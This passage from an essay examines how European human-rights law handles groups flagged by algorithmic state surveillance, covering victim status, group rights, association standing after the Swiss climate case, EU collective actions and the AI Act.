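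*Glukhin v. Russia* (July 2023) did concern an algorithm, but one that led to a particular man. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police found pictures of this online and arrested him in the metro several days later. He argued that they had used facial recognition to identify and then locate him, but he could not prove it because Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology. The Strasbourg Court accepted his account because nothing else explained how they had found him so quickly, and it held that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. Glukhin could persuade the judges without a record because he had been arrested and prosecuted, whereas the 9,800 subscribers would have no such event to point to.

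## How have scholars received the argument, and what could replace the individual victim?

In March 2026, Tilburg University's page for *Algorithmic state surveillance* listed 17 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. That count doesn't show how many of the citing works engage with Kosta's argument. A web search for the title turns up no published critique, though a longer work could contain one.

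At least one work that cites Kosta does not discuss the argument about agency. Wernick (2023), in *Ordre public exceptions for algorithmic surveillance patents*, asks whether European patent law should refuse patents on surveillance technology that endangers human rights, and mostly answers no, partly because a patent makes public how the technology works. Wernick cites Kosta in a single footnote, to support the observation that machine learning lets the authorities filter a whole population into groups instead of targeting particular people.

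Ulbricht and Yeung, the editors of the special issue, discuss the argument most fully. They summarise it in a paragraph and conclude that scholars should look harder at the limits of using rights to hold algorithms to account. They suggest that individual claims may fail to protect collective goods and group interests that the cumulative effect of algorithms gradually wears down. This goes a little beyond Kosta's point that victims can't be found. In the invented country, each person flagged might have only a trivial complaint even if the state told all of them, but Ulbricht and Yeung are worried about the combined effect of all the flags.

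Ulbricht and Yeung's approval is weak evidence that the argument is right. They chose the article for a special issue examining Yeung's own concept of algorithmic regulation, and Kosta builds on Yeung's classification of algorithmic regulation systems. Editors also rarely attack contributions in their introductions to special issues.

Rocco Bellanova and Marieke de Goede offer better support in the same issue, although they were studying a different question. They examined air-passenger records and a programme that searches international bank-transfer data for terrorist financing. Ulbricht and Yeung report that the pair found formal redress procedures that people can hardly use in practice. The pair also describe being flagged for extra checks as inconvenient and worrying for travellers, although officials don't regard it as a punishment. Unlike these travellers, someone whose call records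 match a pattern doesn't notice that anything has happened.

### A parallel argument about the individual

Sue Anne Teo, a human-rights scholar at Lund University, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Teo (2022), in *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Challenge the Conceptual Foundations of the Human Rights*, argues that the harms AI causes differ from those human-rights law was designed for in how noticeable they are, when they happen and what causes them. Teo (2025), in *The Unbearable Likeness of Being*, adds that people who want to rely on human rights must know that they have suffered a more than trivial detriment. When software shows each person something different, they also have nobody to compare themselves with.

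Crediting Kosta with this would be wrong, because neither the notes to the 2022 article nor the reference list of the 2025 one mentions her. They do cite Yeung and the literature on group privacy, so the resemblance probably comes from shared reading.

Teo's objection is also deeper than Kosta's. Kosta asks who can complain about being sorted, while Teo objects to the sorting itself, because people have no say in how a system classifies them. The system groups them with strangers they resemble and disregards the relationships in which they live. If Teo is right, giving rights to the group that the software made may be a poor remedy, since it would treat the software's category as the one that matters.

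Wayne Wobcke, a computer scientist whose reply was published with the 2025 article, doubts that the problem is new or specific to machine learning. He argues that website users know companies track them and can adjust what they do. This argument works less well for secret surveillance, because people can't anticipate a pattern nobody has told them about. Wobcke also suggests that society, rather than each individual, needs a say in what data the state collects for national security, which suits Kosta's subject better. He recommends asking whether the Convention gives rights to groups, and how a court should balance those against individual rights.

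### A right that belongs to the group

Kosta offers no replacement for the individual victim, but others have made proposals. Kosta cites two from 2017, one for a group right to privacy and one for allowing groups singled out by algorithms to bring claims. The Swiss climate judgment, the EU directive on collective actions and the AI Act all came after the article.

The collection *Group Privacy* (2017), edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, asks whether a group's privacy is the sum of its members' privacy or something the group has as a group. Floridi defends the second view. He compares most people to sardines. Each sardine may think the fishermen are after it, but they want the shoal, so the shoal needs protection. On this view, a court could find that a state had wronged a group without finding that it had wronged any particular member.

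This would directly address the hypothetical software that flagged one immigrant district far more often than others, because no single resident would have to prove much.

It is hard to say who would exercise the right. Van der Sloot himself points out, in a passage that Teo quotes, that software can create a group profile in a split second and that the group's membership may change daily or more often. The group might no longer exist by the time a court heard the case. Its members might also disagree about what they want. Some people who changed SIM cards twice this year might want the state to drop the pattern, while others might prefer a more accurate one that cleared them and still caught criminals.

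Residents of the immigrant district have less of this problem. They know where they live, may already have associations, and could rely on existing discrimination law if they had the figures. Groups that existed before the software identified them can therefore use a group right most easily, but they also need it least.

### Letting the algorithm's group into court

Quirine Eijkman's chapter in the same collection concerns human-rights organisations that challenge bulk interception in court. Eijkman proposes that courts admit complaints from groups that algorithms have singled out, a more modest step than creating a new right. The Strasbourg Court could, in principle, read the Convention's words "group of individuals" to include people grouped by software.

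Someone would still have to sign the application, and Article 35 of the Convention forbids the Court to consider anonymous ones. Members who don't know they belong to the group can't authorise a lawyer. If an official discovered the list and told the members, they would become ordinary identified victims and would no longer need the new rule.

The Court has also been strict with people who rely on belonging to a group. In *A.M. and Others v. Poland* (2023), women challenged a ruling that restricted abortion, arguing that it put all women of child-bearing age at risk. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, each applicant needed "reasonable and convincing evidence" that the ruling would affect her. Some said they had medical conditions that raised the risk of foetal malformation but supplied no medical documents, and others said only that they were planning a pregnancy. The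 Court rejected the complaints as too remote and abstract. Those women knew which group they belonged to and could, in theory, have obtained a doctor's letter, but people have no way to document that they fit an algorithm's secret pattern.

A court could address this by appointing a lawyer with security clearance to represent everyone the software had flagged. The lawyer could examine the pattern and the lists without revealing them. But this requires a case already under way and an agency that keeps the lists, so it would do more to improve a hearing than to help anyone bring a case.

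### Associations, after the Swiss climate case

The most developed model comes from *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (April 2024), in which an association of more than 2,000 older women and four individual women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The European Court of Human Rights refused to hear the four women's individual complaints. To bring such a complaint, an individual must be exposed to the effects of climate change with high intensity and have a pressing need for individual protection because the state has not taken reasonable measures to reduce the harm. The Court described this threshold as especially high.

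It was more generous to the association. An association may bring a climate case if it meets these conditions:

- It is lawfully established in the country concerned, or has standing to act there.
- Its statutes give it a dedicated purpose of defending the human rights of its members or of other affected people in that country, which may include protecting them against climate change.
- It is genuinely qualified and representative to act for members or other people in the country who face specific threats from climate change to their life, health or well-being.

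The judges also consider factors such as whether the association is non-profit, what it does, how many members it has and how openly it is run. The association does not have to show that the people it represents would themselves count as victims. Sefkow-Werner (2025), in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*, describes the criteria for the association as mostly formal, whereas the threshold for individuals is high. The judges found only the association's application admissible, and the association won.

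An association can act for affected people without proving that any of them is a victim, which is promising for Kosta's problem. A digital-rights organisation could easily meet the conditions on legal status and purpose, but it would find it harder to show that it represents the people affected. The Swiss association spoke for older women, whom heat endangers more than most people, and anyone could check its members' ages. An organisation that wanted to speak for the 9,800 people flagged each week could not say who they were or whether any had joined. It would do better to claim to represent telephone subscribers in general, since the software scans all of them and might flag any of them.

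Associations can already bring surveillance cases in their own name, as *Liberty* and *Green Alliance* did, because they have their own correspondence and premises. They would gain little from the climate rule in countries without an effective remedy. The rule would matter in countries such as France and the United Kingdom, where an applicant has to show a personal risk, because an association could point to the risk to subscribers instead of its own.

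But the Strasbourg Court may well refuse to extend the rule that far. It justified the rule by special features of climate change, including the burden on future generations, and in January 2025 it declined to apply the rule to associations in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, a case about toxic waste around Naples. Surveillance has even less in common with climate change than pollution does. The judges could also say that people in France don't need an association to act for them in Strasbourg because they can turn to the Conseil d'État.

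An association would still usually have to try the national remedies, and those in France and Bulgaria, for example, are designed for individuals. In the climate judgment, the Court also found that Switzerland had violated the right of access to a court because, as Sefkow-Werner puts it, the Swiss courts "did not engage seriously with the applicant association's action". A similar ruling on surveillance would give national tribunals a reason to examine a search pattern at an association's request, without looking for one person's file.

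### What collective actions in the EU can and cannot do

EU data protection and consumer law has already dealt with groups whose members cannot all be identified. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can mandate a non-profit body to act for them, and member states may let such bodies act without a mandate. In April 2022, the EU Court of Justice held in a case against Meta that a consumer association could sue over unlawful data processing without a mandate. The association did not have to identify each affected person beforehand, and describing a category of people could be enough.

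An EU directive of November 2020 on representative actions requires every member state to let approved organisations sue businesses on behalf of consumers. These organisations can ask a court to stop a practice without any consumer's mandate, and the order protects everyone exposed to the practice, including unidentified people. If an organisation seeks compensation, somebody has to establish which consumers are entitled to it. Member states may choose an opt-in or opt-out system for these claims, but consumers living in other countries always have to opt in.

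This split makes it hard for groups inferred by software to bring claims when money is at stake. The members don't know that a company has classed them as likely to default or easy to persuade, so they don't come forward, and the company may since have changed the classes. Some courts have made it easier to show support for a claim. In a Dutch case against Oracle and Salesforce over the data of internet users throughout the Netherlands, "likes" on a web page and backing from civil-society organisations counted as evidence that people supported the action. Such evidence shows that many people object to the tracking, but it doesn't identify who the software placed in any particular class.

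For the flagged subscribers, an order to stop would usually matter more than compensation. EU law is therefore a useful model for Kosta's question, because it separates the power to stop a practice from the task of finding everyone it harmed. But it offers little remedy against the state. The directive covers consumers and businesses, so it would not help a welfare claimant picked out by an automated fraud check, let alone someone complaining about an intelligence agency. The GDPR does not apply to national security, and police work falls under a separate EU directive.

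### Groups in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) refers repeatedly to "groups of persons". Its ban on certain kinds of social scoring, for instance, covers groups as well as individuals. Public bodies that use certain high-risk systems must first assess which categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect. The Act gives those groups no right to sue as groups. Organisations can use the directive on representative actions to enforce the Act, but only on behalf of consumers.

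The EU's AI Act does contain one way to complain without a victim. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act may complain to the national authority that supervises the market. A digital-rights group could do this without showing that the system had affected it or anybody it knew. However, the authority's task is to enforce the Act, not to decide, as a court could, whether the state has violated a human right.

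How far this helps with surveillance depends on who is watching and why. Article 2 excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses them. The French black boxes would therefore almost certainly fall outside the Act, even where a telephone company runs the software. In *La Quadrature du Net*, by contrast, the EU Court of Justice could examine the French law because that law required companies to process their customers' data, which brought it under EU privacy rules.

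The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the police also use a national-security system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use. In the invented country, a police force that ran the weekly scan to find drug dealers would probably be using a high-risk system, because the software profiles people to detect crime. The force would have to assess in advance which groups the scan might affect, and might discover the problem with the immigrant district before anybody complained. But police forces register such systems in a part of the EU database that is closed to the public, so an organisation that wanted to complain under Article 85 would first have to find out that the scan existed.
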